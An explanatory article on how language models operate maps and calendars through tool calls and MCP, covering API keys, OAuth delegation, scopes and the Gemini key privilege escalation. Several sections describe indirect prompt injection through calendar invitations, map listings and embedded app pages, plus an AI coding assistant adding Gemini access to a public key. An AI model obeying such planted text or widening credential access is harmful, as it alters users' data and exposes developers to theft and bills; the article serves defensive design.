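# Letting a language model operate maps and calendars: authentication, permission and unintended actions

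## How a language model operates a map or a calendar

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, so it cannot move a map or change a calendar by itself. Many assistants can do both because developers have connected the model to other software through *tool calls*. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a function and gives its arguments, the values the function should work with. Other software then runs the function. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own."

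A map or calendar provider checks whether each request comes from a party it recognises and whether that party is allowed to do what it asks. A request can pass both checks and still have a result the user didn't want. The model may have picked the wrong meeting, or followed an instruction that a stranger wrote into an invitation.

### The parties

The *user* types or speaks a request. The *model* reads it and writes either an answer or a tool call. The *client* is the user's software, which connects the model to everything else. It can be a chat application, a web page or a phone assistant. The client passes the user's words to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. The *service* is the third party whose map or calendar the client operates. Google, for example, provides both.

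Outsiders who take no part in the conversation can also write text that the model later reads. Anyone who sends a calendar invitation writes its title and description, and businesses and reviewers supply much of the text in a map listing. These people have no credentials for the user's account, but their text reaches the model through the same channel as the dates, times and addresses the user asked about.

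### The tool-call cycle

Before the user says anything, the developer prepares a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. The description is written in ordinary prose for the model to read, and it can be long. In Google's *MCP Reference* for its maps server, the entry for the place-search tool explains when to call it, how to phrase a query and which options cost more.

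The client sends this list to the model together with the user's message. The model's response may contain a tool call, which consists of a function name and labelled values in JSON, a plain-text data format. The client extracts the values and runs the operation, which for an outside service means sending a request over the internet. It then sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. The client repeats these steps until the model responds with a final answer instead of another tool call. As Anthropic explains, the model never receives the code behind a tool, only the schema and the result.

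Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, on its own servers instead of leaving them to the client, and the developer's software only reads the results. Even then, software outside the model executes the tools.

The client also holds the credential, the data a service accepts as proof that it should handle a request. An internet request has headers, which carry information about the request, and a body, which carries its content. The sample calendar request in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* has the credential in a header and the tool's name and arguments in the body. The model supplies the name and arguments, and the client adds the header. Google's *Grounding AI agents with real-world geospatial context using Maps Grounding Lite MCP*, a tutorial on building a travel assistant, follows the same pattern for maps. Its code loads a key from the developer's settings and puts it in a header,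 and the key appears nowhere in the instructions for the model.

This keeps the credential out of the model's text, where the model might repeat it to someone. It also means the header looks the same whether the arguments came from a correct reading of the user's request, a mistake, or a sentence that an outsider planted.

### One request, four calls

Suppose that on Wednesday, October 7, 2026, a user says: "Show me the clinic on the map and move my three o'clock meeting to Friday." The client is a web page with a chat box beside a map, and its developer has connected it to Google's place search and Google Calendar. Earlier in the conversation the user mentioned living in Leeds. The model might write these four calls (the coordinates, the event identifier and the argument names for `fly_to` are invented):

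```
search_places  {"text_query": "medical clinic in Leeds, UK"}

fly_to         {"latitude": 53.801, "longitude": -1.549, "zoom": 16}

list_events    {"startTime": "2026-10-07T15:00:00",
                "endTime": "2026-10-07T16:00:00"}

update_event   {"eventId": "evt_7f3k",
                "startTime": "2026-10-09T15:00:00"}
```

The model sends the place search to the map service. The user said only "the clinic," so the model added Leeds. Under Google's description of `search_places`, a search must include enough information to locate it, and the model should add a city if the user's wording is ambiguous. By default, the service returns up to five places, with coordinates and a written summary, and the model must choose one.

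Moving the map works differently because the client does it inside the page. `fly_to` comes from *MCP Web Map*, a prototype from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. Its tools run in the user's browser and control a map that the page has already drawn. The page may then download map images for the new area, but the command is not sent to any outside service, and there is no account for it to change.

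The client reads the calendar in the third call. According to the `list_events` entry in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, a request without times covers the next seven days of the user's primary calendar, so the model limits the request to the hour the user mentioned. For each event, the model can receive the title, description, location, organiser and list of attendees. If someone else arranged the meeting, someone other than the user wrote most of this information.

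The last call changes the calendar. `update_event` requires only the event identifier, and Google leaves unset fields unchanged. If the call gives a new start without a new end, the meeting keeps its length, so the identifier and the new start are enough to move it. The model also left out the setting for email notifications, which defaults to "ALL" according to the Google reference. Although the user never mentioned email, all attendees will get one about the change.

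Later calls also depend on the results of earlier ones. The model cannot write a `fly_to` call until it has coordinates from the search, or an `update_event` call until it has an identifier from the calendar. Anthropic's documentation gives a similar example, in which one tool finds the user's location and the model copies it into a weather request. Chaining calls this way makes them useful, but it also lets text from a read influence a write. If the search returns the wrong clinic first, the map may fly there. If a meeting's description contains an instruction, the model has read it by the time it decides what to change.

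### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

Developers used to write separate connecting code for each service, and each piece had its own way of formatting requests and handling errors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces much of this code. A calendar provider, or anyone else, can run an MCP *server*, a program that presents a system's functions as tools. Any client that follows the standard can use those tools.

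The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines the two main messages. The client sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and schemas of a server's tools. It sends `tools/call` with a tool's name and arguments, and gets back a result. The same two messages can be used for the clinic and the meeting. They can also be used for `fly_to`, since the World Resources Institute built its prototype to find out whether MCP could work inside a browser page.

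The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the "host," which is the application as a whole, from the "clients" it creates, one for each server it connects to. The host manages consent and keeps the full conversation. Host and clients are all parts of the user's software, so they can count as one party when asking who acted and with whose authority.

The July 28 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made every request self-contained, so each one carries the protocol version and details of the client software that sent it. A server can also respond to a call by requesting input from the user, such as a missing value or a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

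MCP also distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from execution errors, such as a call that fails because a date is in the wrong format. The client should show execution errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. A well-formed request to move the wrong meeting succeeds, so it produces no error for the model to correct.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project leaves each application to decide how to use its model and manage the text the model sees. Human control is largely up to the application too. The specification states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a tool call, which in internet standards means a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. MCP clients could therefore range from those that ask the user before every calendar change to those that never ask.

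MCP is also designed so that servers cannot read the whole conversation. This is good for privacy, since a map provider does not need to know about the user's meetings. But the calendar server receives an event identifier and a new time without the user's request, so it cannot check whether the user was talking about a different meeting.

### Authentication, authorization and injected instructions

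*Authentication* means establishing who or what is making a request, and *authorization* means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. A border officer authenticates a traveller by comparing their face with their passport, and decides whether to authorize their entry by checking for a valid visa.

An API key is a string that identifies the developer's project to a service, usually for billing. It does not identify the user. An access token lets a client use part of a particular user's account for a limited time. The user normally grants it through OAuth, a standard procedure for giving such access without sharing a password.

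A *scope* is a named permission that comes with an access token. Google accepts a read-only scope for `list_events` but requires a broader one for `update_event`, a difference developers can overlook. Google's setup guide, *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, describes a server that can create, update and delete events, but none of the three scopes it lists for developers to add permits changing an event. A client with only those scopes could find the three o'clock meeting but could not move it.

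That configuration may suit an assistant that only answers questions about the user's week. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a program should have no more authority than its work requires, and this assistant doesn't need permission to change events. MCP also lets a server apply the principle to the tool list by leaving out any tool that the client's scopes do not cover. The list given to the model would then not include `update_event`.

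*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which an outsider places instructions in content that the model reads while working for the user. The attack is possible because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of a calendar event all reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow only the user's instructions and treat the event as information. Google's setup guide warns that events from unverified sources may contain hidden instructions, and that a client with access to the calendar server can modify or delete the user's data.

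Engineers have traditionally separated security, which deals with malicious people, from safety, which deals with systems that misbehave without anyone's malice. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP's risks, argues that MCP makes the two harder to separate, since an attacker can do damage by planting a document that causes the model to misbehave. The user might not be able to tell the difference either, because a meeting moved to the wrong day looks the same whether an attacker or a misreading caused the change.

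### Four questions about one request

The request about the clinic and the meeting raises four separate questions: who is asking, what the credential permits, what the user meant, and whether the result can be undone. People can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The access token links a calendar change to a user's account and to a client that the user approved. Google also requires developers to mark such a client as an AI-powered agent before it may use the calendar server, and may reject its requests otherwise. Google can therefore tell that a model is probably involved, but not whether the user's request or someone's invitation led the model to write the call.

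The credential usually permits much more than the user requested, because a scope covers a type of operation. A token that allows the client to move the three o'clock meeting will generally allow it to move the four o'clock meeting too, and the service has no basis for rejecting that change.

No field in any of the four calls records what the user meant. There may be several clinics in Leeds and two meetings at three o'clock. "Friday" probably means this Friday at the same hour, but the user did not say so and may already be busy then. Google tries to manage such gaps through its tool descriptions, somewhat unevenly. It requires the model to ask the user for a missing starting point when getting directions, but to fill in a missing location when searching for a place. For `update_event`, Google explains how to look up an event's identifier but not what to do when two events match.

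Whether the result can be undone depends on the call. The user can drag the map back. The place search changed nothing, but the query has left the user's device and may have cost the developer money. The user can move the meeting back to Wednesday, but the emails have already gone out, and moving it back may well send more.

Services can label their tools as destructive or not. Google labels `update_event` as not destructive, which is defined to mean that the tool can only add things, but the tool can overwrite a meeting's title and remove people from it. MCP requires clients to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server, though many users would presumably trust Google's. Google suggests that clients can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, so a client that relied on this label might move a meeting without asking.

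## Authentication in the map case: API keys and commands carried out inside the client

Of the two map commands in the clinic request, only `search_places` went to Google, which could have refused it. The `fly_to` command ran inside the client, where no outside party could refuse it, so any limits on it must be built into the client.

### Commands that stay in the browser

The World Resources Institute (WRI) built *MCP Web Map* on MapLibre GL JS, a library that web pages use to draw maps, and gave the model eight tools. The model can move the map to a point with `fly_to` or to an area with `fit_bounds`, and `get_view` returns what the map shows. It can list the map's layers with `list_layers` and turn a layer, such as satellite images, on or off with `set_visibility`. It can also mark features on the map with `show_popup` and `highlight`, and remove the highlighting with `clear_highlight`.

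The tools run in a web worker, a background process that the browser keeps separate from the visible page so that slow work does not freeze it. The page passes the model's tool call to the worker, which sends back a message that moves the map. WRI deliberately left out any server of its own. Its design requires only one credential, an API key for the model, which users supply themselves from Anthropic, Google or OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many models. The key determines who pays for the model's text and is not used for the map.

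No server checks whether the user may move the map, though other things limit what the model can do. Such a check would add little, because anyone viewing the page can already drag the map by hand, and `fly_to` gives the model no power that the user lacks.

The tool list is one limit on what the model can do. WRI chose not to offer spatial analysis, data queries or the creation of new layers. If a user asks for these, or an outsider plants an instruction to do them, the page has no function for the model to call.

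The client can also check arguments before it runs a tool. A few lines of code can reject a latitude of 530 or a layer that the map never loaded. The developer has to write this code, because the schema sent to the model only describes what the arguments should look like. These checks catch impossible values, but not valid coordinates for the wrong clinic in Leeds.

The browser adds a sandbox, which restricts what any web page can reach. A page cannot normally open files on the user's computer or read email in another tab, and the same restrictions apply to a tool that runs inside the page.

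Finally, the browser controls access to the device. WRI's list has no tool for finding the user's location, but a developer might add one so that people could ask for the nearest clinic. The browser would then ask the user for permission before giving the page their location. The user's answer applies to the whole website, and browsers can remember it, so permission given in the morning may cover a lookup that the model starts in the afternoon. The browser doesn't distinguish between lookups started by the user and those started by the model.

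These limits keep the damage small, but they don't ensure that the map is correct. If a model hides a layer of flood warnings, nothing changes outside the screen, but the user may still drive into a flooded street. Local commands can also reveal private information. The result of `get_view` goes into the conversation, which is sent to the company that runs the model, so a user who has zoomed in on their own house has given that company a good idea of where they live. The risk is greater on a phone, where injected text can trigger an assistant's local tools and those tools may open other applications.

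WRI worries about the prototype's reliability and usability, which better credentials would not improve. It would count the experiment as a failure if models could not reliably choose the right tool from the names and schemas, or if controlling a map by chat was slower and more awkward than clicking on it.

### Maps embedded in a chat

One developer wrote both the chat box and the map in WRI's prototype, but in a general chat application the map may come from someone else. MCP Apps, an extension that the Model Context Protocol project announced in January 2026, lets a server return an interactive web page that appears inside the conversation. One of the project's sample servers returns a map that the user can pan and zoom without typing. To display such a page, the client runs code that its developer did not write.

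The tool's description gives the page's address, which begins with `ui://`. The client fetches the page from the server, sometimes before the model calls the tool, and displays it in a sandboxed iframe. An iframe is a web page inside another web page, and sandboxing removes most of its access to the surrounding page. The two pages can then communicate only through structured messages, which the client can log.

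According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the embedded page cannot read or alter the surrounding page, run scripts in it, redirect it to another address, or read the client's cookies or stored data. A malicious map page could not, for instance, copy the cookie that keeps the user logged in to the chat application.

The embedded page can still send the client requests to call tools, post messages into the conversation, open links in the user's browser, add text to what the model will read next, and use the camera or microphone. The client decides which requests to honour. It may restrict the tools available to the page, switch off links, and require the user to approve every tool call the page starts. The announcement describes this approval as optional, so a client can support MCP Apps without it.

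In an example from the documentation, an embedded page can request an outcome such as scheduling a meeting, and the client arranges it through whatever calendar the user has already connected, subject to the user's consent. A map provider could therefore request a calendar change without holding a calendar credential. The client would send the change with its own access token, and the calendar service would receive an ordinary request from a client that the user had approved. The sandbox keeps the token from the map, but only the consent step prevents the map from using the client's access to the calendar. Text that the page adds to the model's context could also carry injected instructions.

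### What an API key identifies

Commercial map services usually require an API key with each place search. Google ties each standard key to a Google Cloud project, which a developer uses to enable and pay for Google's services. Everyone who uses the developer's page therefore sends the same key.

A key for a map on a web page cannot be secret. The visitor's browser requests the map from Google, so it must have the key, and anyone can find the key by viewing the page's source code. Google intended this. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that Google's instructions for Maps tell developers to paste the key into the page. Google's security checklist for Firebase, a set of services for building apps, states that API keys are not secrets. Someone who copies a map key can load maps at the developer's expense, which is a nuisance, but the maps are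 public.

Developers can reduce the nuisance with an application restriction, which limits where requests may come from. For a website, the developer lists the site's addresses, and Google compares them with the referrer, a header in which the browser gives the address of the page that made the request. If another website copies the key, its visitors' browsers will send that site's address and Google will refuse the requests. But a program running outside a browser can set the header to any value, so Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security scans, also recommends a quota and a budget alert.

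An API restriction lists the Google services that a key may call. Google checks each request against this list on its own servers, so a caller cannot bypass it by changing a header. Someone who steals a key limited to maps services can use it only for those services. According to Abbi Labs' summary, Google advises putting one application restriction and at least one API restriction on every Maps key. The guide also recommends a separate key for each application.

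When the client's requests go through the developer's own server, the key can stay on that server, so visitors never receive it. The developer can then restrict the key to the server's IP address, which is much harder to fake than a referrer.

### A key or a sign-in

The service behind `search_places` accepts either an API key in the `X-Goog-Api-Key` header or an OAuth access token in the `Authorization` header, according to Google's *Maps Experience agent tools*, the documentation for what used to be Maps Grounding Lite. The token needs one scope, `maps-platform.mapstools`.

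Google can identify which project to bill from a key. With a token, it can also connect the search to the Google account whose owner signed in and approved the client, which may be the user's or, if the developer set up the connection for everybody, the developer's. This makes little difference to the service. Google describes the same tools and prices for both credentials and counts usage by project.

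An API key is enough here because places, routes and weather forecasts are not private records. Google returns much the same results to everyone, so it doesn't need to identify the user first. The requests, however, can contain private information. A search for a clinic reveals something about the person who typed it, and a request for directions from a home address reveals more. With a key alone, Google receives that text without a name attached, but if the user signs in, Google can link it to an account. For this service, stronger authentication may therefore reduce the user's privacy somewhat while protecting very little that belongs to them.

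### How map keys came to open Gemini

Publicly visible API keys were tolerable as long as they gave no access to anything private. Google then launched the Gemini API, which developers use to access its language models, and accepted the same kind of key for it.

Leon, a researcher at the security company Truffle Security, describes how a key made for displaying a map can come to give access to Gemini. A developer creates the key and puts it in a public web page, as Google recommends. Perhaps three years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same project. Anyone can then use the key from the web page to call Gemini, as with any other key in the project that has no API restriction. Google sent no email and showed no confirmation box to warn developers of this change. New keys had no API restriction by default, so developers who kept the default settings were exposed.

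The old map key had come to give access to Gemini as well. A stranger with the key could use a one-line command to request files that developers had uploaded and text they had cached for repeated use. The stranger could also run Google's models at the project's expense, or use up the project's quota so that its own requests failed.

To find out how common this was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 tebibytes of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that could reach Gemini. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the company verified the keys by requesting Gemini's list of models. This harmless request shows that Gemini accepted the key, but not whether the project had any private files to steal. The keys' owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had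 been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

Truffle Security sells tools that search for leaked credentials, and Leon's post recommends its scanner, TruffleHog, so the company had a commercial reason to make the problem sound serious. Still, Google asked for the full list of keys and began to block them, which suggests the problem was real. It is harder to judge from the figure how widespread the problem was, because Leon does not say how many Google keys the archive contained in total. The figure also leaves out mobile apps. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports that Quokka, a mobile security firm, found more than 35,000 different Google keys in 39.5 percent of 250,000 apps. However, Quokka counted embedded keys, many of which may never have had access to Gemini.

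Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. That reply has some merit, since developers could restrict their keys, and Google's console displayed a warning about unauthorised use when they didn't. An unrestricted key worked with every service in the project, as described in its settings.

Leon calls the problem a privilege escalation, meaning that somebody can gain powers that nobody meant to give them, rather than a misconfiguration. The developer published a key that Google itself described as safe to publish, and a later decision, possibly by someone else, changed what the key could do. Google changed its position after Truffle Security sent it examples from Google's own websites. It reclassified the report as a bug on December 2 and as a privilege escalation in January. Leon seems right, because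 if Google's own engineers had left such keys in public pages, a warning in the console was not enough for everyone else.

The reported harm was mostly financial. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) describes a Reddit user who claimed that a stolen key had run up $82,314.44 in charges on February 11 and 12, 2026, when the user normally spent $180 a month. The article does not explain how the thief got the key. TechRadar's *Google API keys give attackers unauthorized Gemini AI access* reports that a solo developer blamed a $15,000 bill for the end of a startup, and that CloudSEK, another security firm, had traced such incidents to the same cause. Truffle Security later heard from a small business in Canada with a $10,000 bill and from a developer who put the damage at $1 million. These sums come from the people who received the bills,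 and nobody seems to have audited the figures.

### The June restriction and the September cutoff

Google closed the gap in stages during 2026. On May 7 it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been dormant. On June 19, as Google announced to developers, the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, so an old map key with default settings could no longer reach anyone's Gemini files.

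Keys with explicit restrictions continued to work, even when Gemini was on the list of services they could call. Abbi Labs warns that an AI coding assistant, told to add a feature, may reuse the Google key it finds in the project's code and add Gemini to that key's permitted services. If the key is in a public page, this recreates the old vulnerability.

Google planned to deal with this in September 2026, when the Gemini API would replace all standard keys with a new type called authorization keys, or auth keys. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) welcomed the plan as a fix for the core problem. *The Gemini API key abuse fix is here*, by the cloud consultancy DoiT, told developers that restricting a standard key would help only until September.

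The cutoff may not have happened. In early September, Google was still telling developers in its documentation to switch before the deadline. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent log of changes to that documentation, records that Google removed the notice on September 26. It seems more likely that Google had postponed the change than completed it, because developers would need to be told if standard keys had stopped working. Abbi Labs' guide, dated November 29, 2026 and based on Google's documentation, lists only unrestricted keys as rejected. Until Google confirms the cutoff, developers should assume that a standard key with Gemini on its list still works.

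The September plan applied to the Gemini API, not to maps, so a web page could keep using a standard key to draw its map. Google recommends that developers who use one key for several other services leave Gemini off that key's list of allowed services and create a separate key for Gemini.

### Identifying a project and authenticating a party

An API key on a map page is like the account number on an invoice. Customers need the number to pay the right business, and it does no harm if strangers read it. But if the bank started letting anyone who quoted the number withdraw money, the same number would have to be kept secret.

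A string can identify a project as long as it differs from other projects' strings, but it can authenticate a party entitled to private data only if other people cannot produce it. A published key is therefore suitable only for identification. Google's standard keys ended up being used for both purposes, and the developers who had published them had no reason to notice.

Google ties each auth key to a service account, a Google Cloud identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Google processes requests made with the key under that identity, so a developer can decide what that one program may do. By default, auth keys work only with the Gemini API, so enabling another service later does not automatically give an existing key access to it.

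An auth key is still a string that someone can copy, and a thief who has it can act as the service account until somebody disables it. Google tells developers to treat Gemini keys like passwords and keep them out of web and mobile apps. The app should send its requests to the developer's server, which adds the key and forwards them. Google also says it quickly disables auth keys it detects as leaked.

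An auth key also does not identify the user. A server that calls Gemini for a thousand people presents the same identity each time. If each person has private files, Google cannot decide from the key which files that person may see, so the developer's server must check who is signed in and make that decision.

For developers who connect a model to a map, a key's original purpose is a poor guide to what it can do now, because its access depends on its restrictions and on every service that anyone has since enabled in the project. Leon advises developers to start an audit with their oldest keys, since they are most likely to have made those public under the old advice.

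### A loop of paid searches

An API key can lead to a large bill even when it is secure. Suppose the developer has kept the key on a server and restricted it to the map tools, and nobody has stolen it. The user asks for "the clinic" and the search returns five places. The model judges none of them to be right, so it rewords the query and searches again, gets five similar places, and tries another wording. The client has no rule for when the model should stop searching, so the charges can keep growing.

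All these searches pass Google's checks because the key is valid, the project has billing enabled and the restriction allows map searches. Software that looks for leaked keys won't detect a problem either.

Google charges $7 for 1,000 ordinary requests after the first 10,000 each month. Requests that use certain extra options cost $14 for 1,000 after the first 5,000. A project can make up to 300 place searches a minute. The model has to read each result before it writes the next query, so a single conversation might manage one search every five seconds. Many conversations going wrong at once could reach the limit. Once the free requests have run out, and leaving aside volume discounts, the loop would cost this much:

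| Searches per minute | Searches per day | Daily cost, ordinary | Daily cost, extra options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 17,280 | $121 | $242 |
| 300 | 432,000 | $3,024 | $6,048 |

The model can raise the price of a call on its own, because the options that cost extra are ordinary fields in the tool call. Requesting six places instead of five, for example, doubles the price. Google relies on its tool descriptions to discourage needless use of these options, and suggests that developers add their own instructions. A model that is already making mistakes may fail to follow either. For clients that support it, Google also recommends blocking the expensive arguments before the call is sent.

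The developer pays for all this, and the user may notice only that the answer is slow. Other users share the project's quota, so their searches will fail once runaway searches have used it up. In WRI's prototype, the user would pay instead. A loop of `fly_to` calls costs nothing at the map service, but each round sends the conversation to the model again, and the model's provider charges the user's key.

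Google advises developers to set budget alerts, which notify someone of the spending but don't stop it, so a loop that starts on Friday evening could run until Monday. A low enough quota would stop the loop. Menow's *Gemini peut créer une application avec Google Maps* reports that Google's free demonstration access to Maps allows 100 calls a day for each API. At one search every five seconds, the loop would reach that limit in a little over eight minutes. A hundred people each searching for one clinic would also reach it, so a public application needs a higher limit, which gives less protection against loops.

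A developer can instead have the client count searches and stop after, say, ten for each message from the user. The model would then have to show the user what it had found or ask which clinic they meant.

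## Delegated access to a calendar: how OAuth passes on part of a user's authority

Meetings are private, unlike the clinics on a map, so a calendar service needs to identify whose calendar a client is requesting and check whether that person has agreed. OAuth gives the service both pieces of information.

### Delegation, impersonation and shared passwords

*Delegation* means that one party lets another use some of its rights while the other keeps its own identity. A user who connects a chat application to a calendar might delegate the right to read events. The calendar service can then identify the application as the one reading them and confirm that the user agreed.

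The user could also type their password into the application, which could then do anything the user can, including reading their email and changing the password. The service would treat this as an ordinary sign-in. To revoke the application's access, the user would have to change their password, which would also lock out every other program that relied on the old one.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a standard for trading one token for another, defines *impersonation* as a case where one party holds another party's rights and is "indistinguishable" from that party to any service that receives the token. The rights may cover only a few scopes or last only an hour. But if an impersonating client moves a meeting, the service can record only that the user moved it.

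An office assistant who signs a letter in their own name "on behalf of" a manager is a delegate. If the assistant instead stamps the letter with the manager's signature, even with permission, recipients cannot tell who signed it.

### From the consent screen to the first call

Suppose the user is connecting the calendar for the first time and the client only needs to read events. OAuth adds another party, the *authorization server*, which signs the user in and issues tokens. Either the calendar provider or a separate company may run this server.

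The client starts by generating a long random string, the *code verifier*, which it keeps to itself. It then computes a *code challenge* from the verifier:

```
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
```

SHA-256 is a hash function. The hash of a string is easy to compute, but there is no known practical way to recover a long random string from its hash. BASE64URL encodes the hash using only characters that are safe in a web address.

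Next, the client opens the user's browser at the authorization server and passes along the details of its request. (The names and values here are invented, and the addresses are shortened.)

```
auth.example.com/authorize
    response_type          code
    client_id              chat.example.net/client.json
    redirect_uri           chat.example.net/callback
    scope                  events:read
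    resource               calendar.example.com
    state                  k29xq7
    code_challenge         Zt4hW...
    code_challenge_method  S256
```

The user signs in on the authorization server's own page. A consent screen then names the client and lists the permissions it requests. If the user approves, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client's address with an *authorization code*, a string that works once and expires quickly. The authorization server must check that this address exactly matches one the client registered, or an attacker could alter the link and receive the code. The server also returns the `state` value unchanged, so the client can discard a response to a request it never made.

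The code has travelled through the browser, where other software may have read it, but it cannot open the calendar by itself. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server along with the verifier. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier, so a thief who copied only the code cannot use it. This check is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires every MCP client to use PKCE, and to stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for it.

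PKCE does not help if an attacker runs one of the authorization servers and tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest server, because the client sends the verifier along with the code. Chat applications are exposed to this *mix-up attack* because they may connect to dozens of services with different authorization servers. The July 28 rules require the client to record which server it sent the user to and compare that with the issuer's name in the response. This check does not protect an honest server that leaves out its name. MCP currently only recommends that servers include the name, but the project expects to require it.

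If everything matches, the authorization server returns an access token. The client puts the token in the header of each request. The calendar server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for this server and carries the right scope. It then returns the user's events.

### Bearer tokens and refresh tokens

Access tokens of this kind are usually *bearer tokens*, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. Someone who copies one from a log file or the client's storage can read the calendar too, and the requests will look legitimate.

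Authorization servers limit this damage by making access tokens expire, often within an hour. The server may also issue a *refresh token* so that the user does not have to sign in again each time an access token expires. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token without showing the user anything.

A thief would gain more from a refresh token than from an access token, since it lasts longer. Code that runs in a web page cannot keep a secret of its own, so MCP requires authorization servers to *rotate* the refresh tokens of such clients. Each use produces a new refresh token and cancels the old one. If a thief and the client both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token, and the server can then shut off access for both.

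Refresh tokens also let an assistant work while the user is away. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an overview for the Agentic AI Foundation, links them to tasks that continue long after the user's last message. A client can request a refresh token by adding the scope `offline_access`, although the authorization server may decline. The calendar server should not list that scope among those it requires, because it never needs a refresh token to answer a request. The client's developer therefore largely decides whether the assistant can still reach the calendar when the user is away. Although the one-hour limit restricts how long a thief can use a stolen access token, it hardly restricts a client that can keep getting new ones.

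### One token for one server

A chat application may hold tokens for a calendar, a mailbox and a company database. If every server accepted every token, a malicious server could use the token it received from the application to open the user's calendar.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, which sets out how MCP uses OAuth, requires the client to name the intended server in the `resource` field, both when it sends the user to the consent screen and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server can then write that name into the token as its *audience*. An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. Clients must send the field even if the authorization server doesn't support it, and the MCP server still has to find a way to verify that the token was issued for it.

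When a company other than the calendar provider runs the MCP server, the server translates tool calls into requests to the provider's own interface. The client's token is meant for the company's server, so the company must not forward it to the provider. It must obtain a separate token from the provider's authorization server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. If the company forwarded a token it could not read, it could not tell its own clients apart. The provider's log might attribute the requests to the wrong sender. Limits on the number of requests per client would also stop working if they depended on the token's audience. Using a separate token has a drawback, though, because the company then holds its own credential for the user's calendar. The company can also be led to use that credential for the wrong person, which is known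 as the confused deputy problem.

### Reading first, then changing an event

An MCP client doesn't need to know a server's permissions in advance. When the client in the example first contacts the calendar server, it has no token, and the server refuses the request:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="events:read",
    resource_metadata="calendar.example.com/.well-known/..."
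```

The code 401 means the request had no valid token. The `scope` field specifies which permission the client should request, and `resource_metadata` gives the address of a file that identifies the authorization server. The client takes the user through the consent screen and receives a token for reading events.

Later, the user asks to move the three o'clock meeting to Friday. The model finds the meeting and writes an `update_event` call, which the client sends with the only token it has:

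```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN-1        (events:read)

tools/call  update_event
            {"eventId": "evt_7f3k",
             "startTime": "2026-10-09T15:00:00"}
```

The server recognises the token but refuses the operation:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="events:write",
    resource_metadata="calendar.example.com/.well-known/..."
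```

The client now begins *step-up authorization*, in which it asks the user for more scopes. It adds the missing scope to the ones it requested before and opens the browser again:

```
scope   events:read events:write
```

If the user approves, the client receives a new token and repeats the call, and the meeting moves:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN-2        (events:read events:write)

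tools/call  update_event
            {"eventId": "evt_7f3k",
             "startTime": "2026-10-09T15:00:00"}
```

If the server keeps refusing, the client should give up after a few attempts.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) added this procedure in November 2025. The user sees the request for write access just after asking for something that requires it, which makes the request easier to judge than a long list of permissions on the first day. The procedure depends on the server offering `update_event` to a client that cannot yet use it. If the server hides tools outside the client's scopes, as MCP also allows, the model is not shown `update_event` and does not call it, so the server never sends the 403 response.

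Step-up can also fail on the client's side. *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a bug report from a user of the code editor Cursor, says the editor displayed the scope error but offered no way to grant the scope. The user had to log out completely and go through consent again. Developers who expect clients to behave like this have a reason to request every permission at the start.

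### Servers outside the rules

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that requires no token can still conform to the protocol. That is reasonable for a server that offers public weather data, but anyone who found the address of a calendar server without authorization could send it commands, unless the operator had protected it in some other way.

The rules also leave out local servers. Many MCP servers are programs users install on their own computers, and the client exchanges text with them directly instead of over the internet. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, these servers should not follow the OAuth rules and should "retrieve credentials from the environment," meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. A user who installs a local calendar server might paste a token or password into a configuration file.

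This is partly reasonable, because the program already runs under the user's account on the user's machine. But the environment can supply any kind of credential, including one that never expires and covers the whole account. The server can't use a 401 response to suggest a smaller scope or a 403 response to trigger a second consent screen. Any other program that can read the configuration file can also take the credential. The July protections therefore don't cover some of the setups where it is easiest to make a careless choice.

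### How permissions accumulate

A server that uses OAuth may omit the `scope` field from its 401 response, because MCP recommends the field but doesn't require it. The client then requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, the server's published list. If that list covers reading, writing, sharing and deletion, a client that only needs to read tomorrow's meetings will request all four.

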